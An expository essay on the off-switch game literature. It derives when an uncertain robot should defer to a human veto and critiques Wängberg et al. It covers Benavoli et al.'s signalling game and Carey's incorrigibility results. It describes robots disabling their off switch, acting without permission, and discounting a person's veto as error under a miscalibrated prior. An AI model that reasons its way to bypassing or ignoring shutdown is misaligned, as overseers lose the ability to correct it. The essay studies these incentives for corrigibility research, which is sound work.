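Ramachandran and Amir's theorem lets an assistant replace the posterior with its mean, but only if the assistant can learn nothing more before it acts. If it can still consult the person, its uncertainty affects what it should do. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this with a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. The robot is considering an action that would give the person utility $U$, while switching off gives 0. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the person, such as disabling the switch.

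A perfectly rational person allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth the average of $U$ or zero, whichever is larger. If the robot expects the action to be good, its gain from waiting instead of acting is

$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]-\mathbb E[U]=\mathbb E[\max(-U,0)]$$

This is the average harm that the veto prevents, and it can't be negative. It is also the value of asking the person whether $U$ is positive. If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

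$$\sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)-\mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the veto adds 0.083. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it adds about 0.000002, so almost any cost of waiting would outweigh it. The robot's reason to defer disappears very quickly as it becomes confident that the action is good.

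People also make mistakes, and a robot that waits will sometimes lose a good action to a mistaken veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with the softmax rule. If μ is positive, the gain from waiting becomes

$$-\mathbb E\left[\frac{U}{1+e^{\alpha U}}\right]$$

This increases with α, and we can find exactly where it crosses zero. The normal density of $U$ is $e^{\mu u/\sigma^2}$ times a function that is the same for $u$ and $-u$. When α equals $2\mu/\sigma^2$, the other factors in the average combine into

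$$\frac{u\,e^{\mu u/\sigma^2}}{1+e^{2\mu u/\sigma^2}}=\frac{u}{e^{-\mu u/\sigma^2}+e^{\mu u/\sigma^2}}$$

Changing the sign of $u$ changes only the sign of this expression, so positive and negative values of $u$ cancel and the average is zero. The robot should therefore wait only if

$$\alpha>\frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, α must be above 2, which means the person has a more than 88 percent chance of allowing an action with a utility of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.25, α must be above 32, which means the person has a less than 4 percent chance of choosing wrongly even when a utility of only 0.1 is at stake.

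Acting without permission can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, so making it as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

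Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to cover any belief and any pattern of human error with five numbers. These are the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average utility $g$ when good and $-b$ when bad, and the probabilities $r_g$ and $r_b$ that the person decides correctly in each case. The values of acting and waiting are

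$$\text{act}=p\,g-(1-p)\,b,\qquad \text{wait}=p\,r_g\,g-(1-p)(1-r_b)\,b$$

Suppose the action is good with probability 0.8, with an average utility of 2 when good and −3 when bad. Acting has an expected utility of 1.0. Waiting for the person to decide has an expected utility of 1.38 if they decide correctly 90 percent of the time and 0.94 if they do so 70 percent of the time, so the robot should wait in the first case but not the second.

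These formulas are less general than Wängberg and colleagues suggest. Multiplying the averages is valid only if the person's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is. Under the softmax rule, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. When the mean and standard deviation are both 1 and α is 2, waiting and acting are exactly equal, but calculating from the five numbers gives a loss of 0.086 for waiting. A robot that used these formulas would fail to consult some people it should have consulted.

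In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) added the step in which the robot learns what the person wants. The person sends a list of preferences, and the robot infers a utility function from it using a Gaussian process prior, then decides whether to defer. The person has bounded rationality and may, for example, choose almost at random between two similar options. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot facing such a person will defer only if it is uncertain about the person's utilities. Uncertainty is not sufficient, because the person may be too unreliable to be worth consulting. If communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's utilities never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

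They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. Robots that used an approximate posterior sometimes deferred, and the choice of approximation made little difference. A robot that used the MAP estimate never deferred. This is a more serious weakness than any small difference in accuracy between the MAP estimate and the posterior mean, because a robot with a single utility function has no reason to ask anything. A robot that kept only the posterior mean would have the same problem.

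Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot knows the distribution from which the person's utilities come, and leave the effect of a different prior to future work. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) had already shown why this assumption matters. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. The machine has a reason to obey a shutdown command because the command is evidence about what the person wants. Carey gives scenarios in which programmers specify the possible reward functions wrongly and this reason disappears.

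The normal model shows how this could happen. Suppose an action is harmful, but a badly chosen prior leads the robot to believe that the action's utility has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If α is 5, well below the threshold of 32, the robot acts without waiting. Even if the person vetoes the action once, the robot attributes the veto mostly to human error. Its estimate of the utility falls only to about 0.7, so the veto has little effect when it is most needed.

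Carey argues for systems that would obey a shutdown command under much weaker assumptions, for example, that one small, verified module works correctly. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, lists three requirements. The module must be able to override the system's actions, the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and the system should have some small incentive to keep it. All three should hold even if the prior or the reward function is wrong, so the incentives cannot come from the system's estimate of what people want. Carey also describes difficulties with some simple ways of achieving this.
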